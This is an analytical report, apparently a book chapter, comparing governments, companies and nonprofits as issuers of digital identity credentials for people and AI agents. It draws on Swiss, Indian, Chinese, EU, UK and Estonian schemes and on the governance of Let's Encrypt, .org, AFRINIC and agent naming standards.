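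A state's legal duties do not bind a foreign chipmaker unless a contract or a law extends them, so anyone judging a government ID should ask who makes the chips, who generates the keys and whether the contract requires those firms to report flaws.

### Letting people see who has read their records

Officials who already have access can abuse it without breaking any cryptography. Estonia guards against this with a data tracker that shows residents which state bodies have looked at their data. If a clerk looks up a former husband's address, he can see that the clerk's agency opened his record and ask why. According to Liisa Pakosta, the minister in charge, the tracker has helped to expose several cases of misuse and a cyberattack (Daily Baltic, *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases*, 2026).

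The tracker has been available since 2017, but agencies take part voluntarily and it covers only 22 databases. In November 2026 the government approved a bill that would extend it to about 300, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service. If parliament passes the bill, people under police surveillance will learn of it only after the proceedings end. Some delay is unavoidable, since a suspect who got an alert would stop talking on the phone. But the delay means the log cannot stop an unlawful investigation while it is under way. The state also keeps the log of its own activity, whereas Certificate Transparency spreads its logs among different organisations.

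### Switzerland votes twice

Switzerland has held two referendums on who should issue a digital ID. In March 2021, 64.4% of voters rejected a law under which the state would have confirmed each applicant's identity from its records, and licensed private companies would have issued the ID and supplied the login. The likely issuers were large companies such as banks, health insurers and state-affiliated organisations, according to Heise's *Switzerland*. The Swiss government's *e-ID Act* attributes the rejection mainly to the role of private companies.

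On 28 September 2025, Swiss voters accepted a new e-ID law by 50.39% to 49.61%, on a turnout of 49.55% (Swiss government's *e-ID law approved at the ballot box* (2025)).

| | 2021 proposal | 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Licensed private companies | Federal government |
| Who runs the system | The companies | Federal government, with a wallet app called swiyu |
| Where the ID is kept | With the issuing company | On the holder's phone |
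| Result | 64.4% against | 50.39% in favour |

Bär & Karrer's *Switzerland Says Yes to E-ID* (2025), a law firm's summary, confirms that the new design has no central database of digital identities. The design also makes it hard for websites to link their records of the same person. The state gives each phone several e-IDs that differ technically. The phone shows each one only once and fetches more when it runs out. If a wine shop and a cinema both check that a customer is over 18, they receive different signatures and cannot tell that they served the same person.

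Unlike the zero-knowledge proofs in *Personhood credentials*, this protection can fail if the wine shop gives its records to the state. The state signed every one of those e-IDs, so if it had kept a record of which phone received each one, it could match that record to the shop's. The protection also doesn't help when the shop asks for a name.

The swing of nearly 15 points is consistent with voters preferring a public issuer, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the privacy design also changed and four years had passed. The second result was also a very weak endorsement, since only about a quarter of the electorate voted yes. Only 7.5 cantons voted in favour, counting half-cantons as half, though an ordinary law doesn't need a majority of cantons (Le News, *Swiss voters back digital IDs and homeowner tax reform*, 2025). Without the Swiss who live abroad, 63.93% of whom voted yes, the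 majority would have shrunk to 50.14% (Rutz, *Switzerland to introduce e-ID*, 2025).

Opponents in 2025 mostly feared that a free and optional ID would become a practical requirement once enough companies asked for it. Several filed complaints with the Federal Supreme Court, and the Swiss government delayed confirming the result until the court had ruled.

The two votes are better evidence than Ide and Sharma's interviews, and they show that trust in a government issuer has limits. Half of Swiss voters voted against a state ID that was optional, free and stored on their own phones.

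### India: a court sets limits and Parliament loosens them

The usual reason to trust a government with this work is that courts can check it. India's Supreme Court has examined Aadhaar more thoroughly than any other court has examined a national ID. K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, brought the case in 2012, and more than a billion people had enrolled by the time five judges ruled on 26 September 2018.

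The court upheld the scheme by four votes to one. The state could require Aadhaar for subsidies and welfare benefits, as in Jharkhand's ration shops, and for income tax. The court barred banks and phone companies from demanding it, and schools from making it a condition of admission. It struck down the provision that let private companies check people against Aadhaar on the basis of a contract alone. It cut the time the state could keep records of each check from five years to six months, and removed a clause that let a single official order disclosure in the name of national security.

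The dissenting judge, D. Y. Chandrachud, would have struck down the whole law. The government had passed it as a money bill, which India's upper house cannot block, and Chandrachud considered that an abuse of the constitution.

Within a year, Parliament restored part of what the court had removed. A 2019 amendment let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar for customers who choose it, provided they also accept other documents. It again allowed disclosure for national security, now on the order of a more senior official, although the court had wanted a judge involved. In January 2025 the government went further and let private firms apply to use Aadhaar checks for services it considers in the public interest.

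The 2019 law did add one real protection, "offline verification", which lets a person show a code signed by UIDAI, Aadhaar's operator. A hotel can check the signature itself, so UIDAI never learns about the visit.

The court did overrule the operator, and nobody can do that when an agent registry or Cloudflare refuses an agent. But the judgment took six years, and by then the scheme was too big to undo. The 2019 law requires consent, but that is a weak safeguard if a bank's staff process an Aadhaar customer in five minutes and make everyone else wait a week.

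### China's online identity service

According to a timeline by the research group China Media Project, China's national online identity service began as a pilot in June 2023, and its rules took effect on 15 July 2025. Users register through an app from the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. They receive an "internet code", a string of letters and digits, and an "internet certificate" that carries it. *New measure to ensure online safety* (Wang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, stresses that the code contains no readable personal information.

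The code does reduce the identity data that platforms can collect. Chinese law already required platforms to collect their users' real identities, so a shopping app or a game company might hold a customer's name and ID number and lose both in a breach. Biometric Update's *China approves Cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme* explains that a platform that accepts the code may not ask for further readable identity data unless a law requires it or the user agrees. The platform learns little more than that a real, verified person is registering.

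The reform gives the police more information. When platforms did the checking, the state had to ask each of them for its records. Now a ministry service does it and can record which person registered on which site and when. The German policy institute DGAP interprets the reform as an attempt to take verification over from private platforms, with fighting fraud as the official reason. The system also allows the authorities to make the holder of a suspicious account prove their identity again. This would be an ordinary precaution for a bank, but a police ministry could use it to interrupt a critic's access to every platform at once.

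*China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), a statement by the human rights organisations CHRD and ARTICLE 19, warned that the draft rules would restrict free expression and hinder the work of rights defenders. The state's handling of the consultation gives their concern some support. The government says it received over 17,000 comments and that the public supported its aims, but censors removed criticism of the plan from the internet.

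China's national digital ID service is officially voluntary, and platforms may not discriminate against people who choose another method. Around the time the rules were published, the ministry counted 16 million downloads of the app, equal to about 1.5% of China's 1.1 billion internet users, so most people were managing without it. But Caixin Global's *China stresses soon to launch national digital ID will be voluntary* (2025) quotes experts who expected a voluntary system to become compulsory in practice, and the official policy of "encouraging" platforms to adopt it supports that expectation. Users can choose only how they identify themselves, because those who decline the police ministry's code must still identify themselves to the platform.

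### The EU wallet, weeks before its deadline

The 2024 regulation that contains Article 45, on website certificates, also obliges every EU member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. The wallet is a phone app for documents backed by state registers, such as an identity card, a driving licence or a disability certificate. Nearly every country will be late. Only three had delivered a wallet by September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, as saying that practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission was still working on the rules for certifying wallets.

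On paper, the wallet has some of the strongest legal protections of any system described here. *Self-Sovereign Identity and eIDAS 2.0* (2026) notes that the regulation puts the wallet under the user's "sole control". The regulation also forbids services from disadvantaging people who don't use it. Businesses must register before they request data from a wallet, and say what data they want. Sokolov (2026), in *Who Assures the Verifier?*, examines how far anyone checks those businesses. This matters because, without checks, a dishonest shop that registers for proof of age could also ask for an address, and most customers would tap "accept".

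The technical protections are less certain. *Enabling SSI-Compliant Use of EUDI Wallet Credentials through Trusted Execution Environment* (2026) points out that the anonymity does not extend to the wallet provider, which can identify its users at all times. In *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026), digital rights groups told Euronews that the safeguards were not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. The regulation limits what a provider may do with this information, but the limit only works if somebody checks that providers comply.

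Payments, part of the original promise, are also late. The Commission has asked the European Payments Council, a banking industry body, to write common rules for approving payments through the wallet. Mayo (2026), in *29. EUDIW hoists a red flag*, takes the request as a sign that the wallet cannot reliably establish who is using it, but banks need shared rules on liability and message formats even when the identity check is sound.

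### Britain drops its scheme

Keir Starmer announced a national digital ID for the UK in September 2025 to curb illegal migration and illegal work. By January 2026, ministers had dropped plans to make workers use it. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in July, scrapped the scheme before he took office. SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) reports a projected cost of £1.8 billion over three years and nearly 3 million signatures on a petition against the scheme. The UK had also scrapped an earlier identity card scheme in 2011.

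UK employers must still confirm that every new employee has the right to work, according to *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026), an AFP report published by New Vision. Government-certified private companies can do some of this checking. In *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans*, Burt (2026) describes that sector as close to mandatory, while the debate about a government wallet continues.

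Britain has ended up close to the arrangement the Swiss rejected in 2021, with private firms doing the work under public supervision. People seem to judge a government ID by its purpose as much as by who issues it, so the two countries do not necessarily disagree about whom to trust. Starmer presented his scheme as immigration enforcement, and at first as compulsory, while the Swiss government offered voters its ID as a free convenience.

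### Can a person authorise an agent?

As of December 2026, neither the EU wallet nor anything in Britain lets Ana give her agent permission to act for her. The EU regulation allows a person to represent another person or a company, but it doesn't provide for software doing so. The wallet also asks its user to approve each disclosure, which doesn't suit an agent that buys a kettle while its owner is asleep. Most countries haven't launched the wallet, but some groups already propose using it for agents. Biometric Update's *EU can rein in AI agents with EUDI Wallets and Business Wallets* reports that WE BUILD, a consortium running one of the wallet's large pilots, has proposed building on the wallet and a related wallet for businesses to identify agents and hold someone accountable for what they do. The login standards group FIDO also sees the wallet as a basis for purchases by agents (McConvey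 (2026), in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*).

Estonia is further along. In June 2026 its prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan for "AI ID codes", which would let software act for people, companies and organisations within limits that others can verify (Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026)). For example, an agent might be allowed only to view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or spend up to a set sum (ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*).

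Luukas Ilves, a former Estonian government chief information officer, explains why Estonia can adapt its digital ID to AI agents more easily than most countries. Every resident has a public 11-digit personal code that works like an address, and state databases already record who may act for whom. An accountant files a client's taxes under her own identity, with rights that the client has granted and can withdraw. An agent that does the same job today uses the client's login, so the tax office sees only the client. In *Built for Delegation* (2026), a personal view, Ilves describes a fix under discussion that would give each person a second code, recognisable by its first digit, for their software to use. The tax office could then see that software had filed the return, whose software it was and what it had permission to do.

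Estonia has since narrowed its plan to register AI agents. Each individual could initially register one agent, and companies could not register any. The code would be kept in a shared register where authorities could look up on whose behalf an agent is acting. Experts told the Estonian public broadcaster that the proposal could create security risks and fail to meet its goals (Daily Baltic, *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous*, 2026). The cabinet approved the bill anyway on 12 November (Teige, *Estonia’s Code for AI*, 2026), but it still needs a vote in parliament.

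With one code per person, if Ana's shopping agent goes wrong, cancelling her code also stops the agent handling her tax return, unless the system can withdraw each agent's permissions separately. The register also creates a new record of what people delegate. Estonia's data tracker would be the natural safeguard if agencies had to log each time they consulted the register.

### The case for and against the state

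Private issuers such as ID.me rely on government documents even when they compete with the state, so a passport office's mistake carries over into their credentials. The state holds the records of births, deaths and immigration and can correct them at the source. It also has a legal duty to serve its residents, and a court can order it to change. A company may drop unprofitable customers or stop serving a country, as World could in Colombia after its shutdown there. When Estonia's cards failed, the government still had to serve the holders, could reach them, and had a remedy ready within weeks.

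Surveillance is the more familiar objection. How serious it is depends heavily on the ID's design, especially on whether the issuer learns of each use.

| System | What the site learns | What the state can learn from each use |
|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar, online check | Yes or no, or basic details with consent | The time and the body that asked, kept for a limited period |
| Aadhaar, offline check | The details in the signed code | Nothing, unless the site shares its records |
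| Chinese internet code | That the user has passed the check | Which platform asked, and when |
| Swiss e-ID | The details that the holder agrees to show | Nothing directly, unless the site shares its records |

India has run both kinds of system under one law, so a state can choose to receive less data. It can also change the rules later, as India's Parliament did on disclosure for national security. A design in which the state never receives the data is therefore safer than one that relies on a law forbidding the state to look at it.

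The power to refuse is harder to remove through design. Someone World rejects can try another issuer, but only Belarus can renew a Belarusian passport. In September 2023 Belarus stopped its embassies from renewing them, which left exiles who were afraid to return with passports that would soon expire. If shops and landlords accepted only agents backed by a government credential, a government could make life abroad much harder for its critics by letting their credentials expire. Courts could not help them, because the courts belong to the same state.

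A website with customers in many countries would have to decide which governments to believe. A government can issue credentials to people who don't exist, for instance to run thousands of fake accounts before a foreign election. A site could catch a state that had issued 12 million credentials to 10 million residents, but not one that had added 10,000 fake ones. There is also no equivalent of a browser's root store from which to remove a country.

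## Nonprofit bodies: standards, funding and control

People who would rather not depend on Cloudflare or on a government often propose a neutral nonprofit. Nonprofit status guarantees only that nobody may take the surplus as profit. Companies can still fund a nonprofit, fill its board and write its rules, and its parent organization can try to sell it.

Neutrality also depends on the job. A body that writes rules is neutral if no participant can push through a text that benefits itself at the others' expense. A body that runs a service, such as issuing certificates, is neutral if it judges all applicants by the same published rules. It also has to keep its machines running and pay its staff after a sponsor leaves. An existing standard still works if its committee stops meeting for a year, but nearly all the website certificates an issuer has signed would expire if it stopped operating for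 that long.

### Let's Encrypt

Let's Encrypt is the best evidence that a nonprofit can issue credentials on a very large scale. The Internet Security Research Group, a Californian charity, runs it as a free certificate authority. People from Mozilla, the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, set up the charity in 2013. Certificates used to cost money and take some skill to install, so many small sites went without. Let's Encrypt removed both obstacles when it opened to the public in December 2015.

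A program on the kettle shop's server requests the certificate, passes the usual test of domain control by posting a random string that Let's Encrypt sends it, and installs the certificate. It repeats the process automatically about every 60 days. The IETF published the protocol, called ACME, as a standard in 2019, and other certificate authorities now use it.

Firefox users loaded about 40% of pages over encrypted connections at the end of 2015 and about 80% by the early 2020s. Browser makers helped push sites to encrypt by labelling unencrypted pages "not secure", but the label would have been much harder to defend while certificates cost money.

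The service is cheap to run. In June 2017 it protected about 46 million websites with 11 staff and a yearly budget of $2.61 million, or 5.7 cents a site. By February 2020 it protected about 192 million with 13 staff and $3.35 million, or 1.7 cents a site. In late 2025 it was issuing ten million certificates on its busiest days.

Corporate sponsors, which have included Mozilla, Google, Cisco, Amazon Web Services and the hosting company OVHcloud, provide most of the funding. Because there are many of them, losing one would hurt the service but probably not close it. Mozilla and Google also run root stores, so they help fund an authority that they have to judge. No public evidence suggests that the funding has made them more lenient towards it.

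Let's Encrypt's size may protect it more than its sponsors do. In February 2020 its staff found a bug in the software that rechecks CAA records, which limit the authorities that may issue certificates for a site. When a certificate covered ten domain names that needed rechecking, the software checked one of them ten times. The bug affected just over three million certificates, and industry rules gave Let's Encrypt five days to revoke them. It revoked about 1.7 million by the deadline and left more than a million in place, because their owners had not replaced them and revoking them would have broken the sites. The browser makers did not punish it. Let's Encrypt made the right decision for the web's users, but a small authority that left more than 40% of its faulty certificates in place could not have counted on the same leniency.

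By most counts, more than half of the websites that have a certificate get it from Let's Encrypt. Its standard certificates last 90 days, and most sites renew them after 60. If Let's Encrypt shut down overnight, those sites' certificates would all stay valid for at least 30 days, and then about 1.7% would expire each day for two months. Let's Encrypt plans to cut the standard lifetime to 45 days in 2028. If sites then renew after 30 days, the first certificates would expire 15 days after a shutdown, and 3.3% would expire each day after that. Because their renewal is automatic, most sites could switch to another certificate authority in time, provided the other authorities could handle hundreds of millions of new customers.

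Despite its charitable status, Let's Encrypt must also obey American sanctions law, so it may have to refuse a site owner for reasons unrelated to the site's security.

### The CA/Browser Forum

The CA/Browser Forum writes the common rules for certificate authorities but runs no service. Its members are either authorities that issue certificates or companies, mainly browser makers, whose software relies on them. Each member has one vote. A ballot passes if at least two-thirds of the issuers that vote and more than half of the browser makers that vote support it, so either group can block the other. Abstentions don't count towards these shares, but the Forum also requires a minimum turnout.

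Two ballots on how long a website certificate may last show how little protection the issuers' veto gives them:

| Ballot | Issuers | Browser makers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: cut the limit from 825 to 398 days | 11 for, 20 against, 2 abstained | 7 for, none against | Failed |
| 2025: cut it in steps from 398 to 47 days | 25 for, none against, 5 abstained | 4 for, none against | Passed |

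In 2019 the issuers defeated the proposal to shorten certificate lifetimes, with only 35% of those voting in favor. A few months later Apple announced that its software would reject certificates issued from September 2020 onward if they lasted more than 398 days, and Google and Mozilla followed. The Forum's rules still allowed longer certificates, but issuers could not sell ones that iPhones would reject.

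No issuer opposed a much stricter limit in 2025. Some had surely changed their minds because automatic renewal had spread, but all of them knew what had happened after the last refusal.

Browser makers can act without the Forum because only their root stores give the Forum's rules any force. The Forum is still useful because certificate authorities can follow one main set of rules instead of four, the arguments happen in public, and members promise free licences for any patents needed to follow the rules. But it can only make recommendations to the companies that own the browsers. A committee that wrote rules for agents would be in much the same position if Cloudflare alone enforced them on a fifth of websites.

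### The attempted sale of .org

Public Interest Registry, a nonprofit, manages the .org domain, which has about ten million names, many of them belonging to charities. Its parent is the Internet Society, another nonprofit, which also supports the IETF. On 13 November 2019 the Internet Society announced that it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion.

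The sale made some financial sense for the Internet Society, which got most of its income, roughly $50 million a year, from the registry. The sale price, invested at 5%, would have brought in about $57 million a year with less risk. Owners of .org names, who had no vote, would have borne the risk instead.

Less than five months earlier, ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the world's domain names, had removed the 10% limit on yearly price rises from the .org contract, although nearly all public comments opposed the change. A former ICANN chief executive was advising Ethos. Ethos promised to keep price rises to an average of 10% a year for eight years, which would have let the wholesale price rise from $9.93 to about $21. Most charities could have afforded that. Opponents had better reason to fear that an owner with $360 million of debt might look for other ways to earn money from the registry,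 or suspend a campaign group's name under pressure from a government or company.

Hundreds of organisations objected to the sale of the .org registry, but only a few bodies had the legal power to stop it. The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. ICANN is a Californian charity, so the state's attorney general supervises it. On 15 April 2020 the attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged ICANN to refuse consent, and its board refused on 30 April. The board objected to replacing a nonprofit with a company that would have to serve its investors, to the debt involved in the deal, and to the lack of a convincing plan to protect .org's users.

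ICANN blocked the sale of the .org registry by using a consent clause in a contract, under pressure from California Attorney General Xavier Becerra. The registry's nonprofit status would not have prevented the sale, since a nonprofit may sell what it owns. ICANN was an imperfect guardian. It had recently given up the limit on .org prices, and it spent months asking for more information before Becerra wrote to it. The Agent Name Service and DNSid both tie an agent's identity to a domain name, so a future registry sale would affect agents as well as websites.

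### AFRINIC

AFRINIC, a nonprofit company in Mauritius, allocates internet addresses to networks in Africa. Its members are mostly the networks that hold the addresses. ICANN recognised it in 2005 as one of the world's five regional registries. By 2019 the old type of address, IPv4, was scarce enough to sell for tens of dollars each, and investigators found that somebody had diverted about four million of AFRINIC's. A long-serving AFRINIC employee was suspected.

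AFRINIC then reviewed who held its addresses. Its largest dispute was with Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles that had received about 6.2 million addresses and leased many to customers outside Africa. At the 2021 market price of roughly $40 each, those addresses were worth about $250 million, while AFRINIC's yearly budget was a few million dollars. AFRINIC moved to take them back, and Cloud Innovation sued. In July 2021 a Mauritian court froze AFRINIC's bank accounts for up to $50 million.

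Cloud Innovation had an arguable case, because AFRINIC had approved the allocations and a registry that can withdraw a network's addresses can put it out of business. But the dispute grew into dozens of lawsuits, which a small nonprofit could hardly afford. In 2022 the board lost its quorum, the minimum number of directors it needed to act. The chief executive's term ended the same year, and AFRINIC could not properly appoint a successor without a working board. In September 2023 a court put AFRINIC under a receiver, an official who manages a company on the court's behalf.

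The receiver held an election in June 2025, stopped it over a disputed proxy vote and annulled it. Cloud Innovation asked the court to wind up AFRINIC. In September 2025 the members elected eight directors, the first full board in three years. The new board inherited the lawsuits and the request to close the organisation.

Several bodies had a reason to intervene, but their powers differed greatly:

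| Who | Source of authority | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The members | AFRINIC's bylaws | Elect directors, once somebody could lawfully call an election |
| Mauritian courts | AFRINIC is a Mauritian company | Freeze its accounts, appoint a receiver, order an election |
| Mauritius's government | Company law | Appoint an inspector, as it did in July 2025 |
| ICANN and the other four registries | ICANN's recognition of AFRINIC | Offer help, and threaten to review the recognition |
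| Other African governments | None over the company | Lobby |

ICANN recognised AFRINIC under a 2001 policy that sets criteria for new registries but has no procedure for replacing a failed one. The registries began to rewrite the policy in 2024, when AFRINIC was already in receivership. During the crisis, only a court in a country of about 1.3 million people could act quickly, and it had to apply company law, which was not designed for overseeing a continent's internet registry.

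AFRINIC's records stayed online, so networks that already had addresses kept working. An agent registry in the same position might do worse, because agents' certificates expire and somebody must renew them. Whoever chooses a registry should find out which country's courts govern it, whether it could pay its lawyers and staff if its accounts were frozen, and who would take over its list.

### Legal entity identifiers

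When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out which firms it owed money to and which owed money to it, because databases used different names for the same company. The G20 governments asked for a single code, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, designed the system around it. The resulting Legal Entity Identifier is a 20-character code for one organisation. The last two characters are used to detect typing errors. Software turns each letter into a number (A is 10, B is 11 and so on), reads the whole code as one long number and divides it by 97, which leaves a remainder of 1 if the code is valid.

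The system has three tiers:

1. The Regulatory Oversight Committee, whose members are more than 60 financial regulators and other public authorities, supervises the system in the public interest.
2. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, a nonprofit that the Financial Stability Board founded in Switzerland in 2014, accredits the issuers, checks their data and publishes the whole database for free.
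3. About 40 accredited issuers, many of them private companies, check each applicant against official business registers, assign the code and charge a yearly fee. They pass part of it to the foundation.

This division avoids several weaknesses of agent registries. A company unhappy with its issuer can move to another and keep its code. Anyone can challenge an entry that looks wrong, and the foundation doesn't compete with the issuers it accredits. Two tiers oversee each issuer, and the top one consists of public bodies, so the industry cannot loosen the rules by its own vote.

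It also shows how much a nonprofit may depend on legal requirements. Companies got codes mostly because regulators required them. In 2018, for example, the EU began barring investment firms from trading for corporate clients that had no code. Even so, only about three million codes exist for the world's hundreds of millions of businesses, and companies have let a large minority of them lapse.

The foundation now wants to extend the system to agents. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a paper in which the foundation calls verifiable organisational identity critical to payments by agents. The proposal would let a recipient find out who sent an agent, what it may do and for how long. It builds on the foundation's existing verifiable identifier, a credential that software can check through a chain of signatures. The foundation vouches for an issuer,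 the issuer signs a credential for a company, and the company signs one for, for example, its purchasing manager.

Agents would be one more link in the chain. If the kettle manufacturer's agent ordered steel, the supplier could follow the signatures from the agent to the manager, the company and the foundation, and would see that the permission covered orders up to $20,000 until Friday. Unlike a domain name, the code identifies an organisation in an official business register. The system does not help Ana, who is not a business. The signatures also show only that the company had authorised the agent, so a bad order from an authorised agent would pass.

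### The Agent Name Service after GoDaddy

The Linux Foundation took over the Agent Name Service, which began at GoDaddy, on 10 November 2026. It had announced the plan on 23 June. In a foundation announcement, chief executive Jim Zemlin credited the project's "neutral governance". The project's eleven backers include Cisco, Infoblox and Salesforce.

A technical steering committee now decides what goes into the Agent Name Service specification. According to Rudra (2026), in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, the committee starts with five seats. Three belong to people from GoDaddy, and the other two belong to Ken Huang of DistributedApps.ai, who led the original research paper, and Michael Kantor of Hashgraph Online. The project must hold its first election within 12 months, after which no company may have half or more of the seats. Meetings are meant to be open to the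 public.

So until the election, GoDaddy's three members can win any vote that needs a simple majority. Starting this way is common, since the people who wrote the code know it best, and the time limit is a safeguard. But Courtney and colleagues left fees, disputes and the allocation of names to a later paper, and somebody still has to decide how the planned federation registry will admit competing registration authorities. If the committee settles those questions before the election, the founding company, GoDaddy, will have decided them. The committee does not yet meet the aim that Infoblox and GoDaddy have stated for both their standards, which is to avoid "single- or concentrated-vendor control", as Channel Post MEA's *Infoblox and GoDaddy Support Open Standards* reports.

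After the election, GoDaddy can hold at most two of the five seats. But the limit applies to each company separately, so two people from GoDaddy, two from another domain firm and one from a certificate authority would satisfy it.

The transfer also covered only part of the work. The Linux Foundation hosts the specification and the sample code, while GoDaddy runs its own registry, Agent Identity. A shop that consults that registry still relies on a publicly traded company, whatever the nonprofit does with the specification.

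Supporters have also oversold the standard. In a Fortune opinion article, *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, writes that every business could use the standard to check whether an agent's software matches its registered version. In June the Linux Foundation (2026) promised that users could verify an agent's permissions and whether its code was unchanged. But the log records only what a provider declared. The Agent Name Service team is more accurate about permissions, writing on the project's website that applications still decide what an agent may do. Sine discloses GoDaddy's role, but a buyer who read only his article would expect too much of the standard.

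### DNSid and KYA-OS

The team behind DNSid, in which owners sign for their own agents, has instead become a separate company. Identity Digital spun it off as Known on 22 September 2026. CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity* reports that Identity Digital remains a strategic investor and founding partner. Known's advisory council includes Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, and Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator. Of the four people who joined the council on 2 December, two are investors and one works for a technology distributor.

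Well-known advisers lend a project credibility but usually have no vote. DNSid is still one company's draft at the IETF, so it has no equivalent of the steering committee and no rule limiting the company's share of control. The IETF could change that by adopting the draft, since a working group would then own the text. The company, Known, could also drop the project if its investors lost interest.

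Vouched, a company that sells identity verification, donated KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a membership body for digital identity standards, in March 2026. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes how the foundation renamed it in April and gave it to a task force with members from several organisations. The earlier name tied it to the Model Context Protocol, but its developers wanted it to work with any agent protocol.

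It relies on decentralised identifiers, which are names that a person, company or agent can create without a central registry. Some types need no domain. The agent carries a signed credential that states the limits of the user's permission. The designers defined three levels of compliance, so that a small firm can begin with its existing logins and add credentials and revocation later. The third level requires audit records that nobody can alter. In early demonstrations, an agent made a purchase while the shop checked which agent was acting, who the human buyer was and whether the buyer had agreed.

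Vouched sells checks on human identity, so it would gain if shops routinely asked who the human buyer is. The foundation's announcement also directs readers to Vouched's website for information about KYA-OS. A task force can correct any resulting bias, and Vouched gave up sole control voluntarily. A shop should still ask whether it needs to know who Ana is to sell her a kettle, or only whether she has agreed to pay.

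### Does the domain industry want to sell what it is standardising?

In the full title of the CircleID article, Wallace accuses the domain industry of wanting to sell agents their names. The industry's own material gives the accusation some support. In *Agent Name Service*, slides for an industry meeting in Manchester, GoDaddy employee Bladel (2026) compares an estimate of more than a billion agents by 2030 with about 350 million registered domain names. In the trade press, Domain Name Wire's *Birth certificates for AI agents* (2026) suggests that the domain business could grow if agents use the DNS for identity.

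*Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, a survey by the German newsletter Domain Brief, found about half a dozen proposals for putting agents into the DNS. One is from Verisign, the registry for .com, and another is from Elliot Noss, who used to run the domain seller Tucows. The IETF held a special session on the subject in Vienna in July but had not formed a working group by September.

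Wei Chen, the chief legal officer of Infoblox, which sells DNS services, gave the industry's reply in the Linux Foundation's June announcement. Chen says organisations can identify agents through names they already own, with "no proprietary namespace and no gatekeeper". Chen is right about the technical side, since a company that owns example.com can create payments.example.com and a thousand other names under it without buying anything. DNSid allows this too, although Ihsanullah recommends a separate domain for each agent. The DNS is also a sensible choice because every website already depends on it and its contracts already include a way to settle disputes over names.

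The amount of money at stake depends almost entirely on that recommendation. Suppose there are a billion agents and a domain costs $10 a year. If every agent used a name its owner already had, the industry would sell no extra domains. If one agent in a hundred got its own domain, the industry would sell ten million more, about as many as the whole of .org, for $100 million a year. If every agent got one, sales would be $10 billion a year. The accusation is therefore strongest against rules or default settings that favour separate domains, and weak against simply using the DNS.

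It also applies to people who own no domain. If Ana runs an agent on her own laptop, she must buy a name or borrow one from a provider that can take it away. Millions of people are in her position, and domain companies have no obvious reason to design a free alternative. A relying party can limit the damage if it accepts agents under shared domains on equal terms and supports at least one free kind of identifier.

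### Checking a nonprofit for capture

The seats on a nonprofit's committee are a better guide to who controls it than its list of supporters. The Global Network Initiative brings technology companies, investors, academics and rights groups together on free expression and privacy, and its *Governance Charter* allows each organisation no more than one representative on the board. That is stricter than the Agent Name Service's limit of just under half the seats. But a limit per company doesn't cover people who work for different firms in the same industry or who consult for a member. ICANN's *Governance Documents* list each director's outside interests, including a relative's employer, and a body that registers agents could publish the same information at almost no cost.

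Funders can also buy seats openly. PQCA's *TAC Charter*, which sets the rules for the technical committee of an alliance on quantum-resistant cryptography, lets each Premier Member appoint one voting member, up to seven in total. The alliance's technical projects also have seats, while researchers nominated by associate members share one. A buyer should ask what a payment buys, what share of the budget comes from the largest funder, and how long the body could run without that funder. Let's Encrypt has many sponsors and could probably lose any one of them. The Internet Society depended on one registry for most of its income, which is a large part of why it tried to sell the registry.

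A free standard can still include patented technology. Verisign (2026) told the IETF in June that it had applied for a patent covering its own agent-naming draft. Verisign's free licence for trying out the design ends when the draft expires or becomes a published IETF document, and drafts expire after six months unless renewed. If the IETF publishes the design, a new free licence begins for the patents that anyone following the standard would have to use. Verisign can cancel that licence for anyone who sues it over patents, and it can still enforce its patents against products that don't fully follow the standard. If the draft lapses, a company that has built on it has no free licence. Terms like these are fairly common at standards bodies, but a small firm should read them before it writes any code.

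The Agent Name Service has a milder gap. Rudra reports that its existing Go, Rust and Java libraries use the MIT licence, which doesn't mention patents, while new code must use Apache 2.0, under which each contributor grants a patent licence for what it contributes. Neither licence covers a firm that writes its own version from the specification, so that firm needs a separate patent promise from the companies that wrote the specification. Trademarks matter too, because whoever owns a standard's name can decide who may claim to follow it. Identity Digital applied for US trademarks when DNSid launched, according to Domain Name Wire's *Identity Digital to offer birth certificates for AI agents* (2026).

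These protections could all be removed by changing the charter. The Agent Name Service is legally a series of LF Projects, LLC, a company through which the Linux Foundation holds many of its projects. The usual charter for such a project lets two-thirds of the whole steering committee amend it, with the approval of LF Projects. That would take four of the five seats, so GoDaddy's three members would need one ally and the foundation's consent to remove the limit on their own seats. If a simple majority could amend the charter, they could remove the limit alone before the first election. The same clause should be checked for rules on sales and closures, because the owners of .org names were protected by a consent requirement that most of them had probably never heard of.

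## Photo and video provenance: who decides which signatures count

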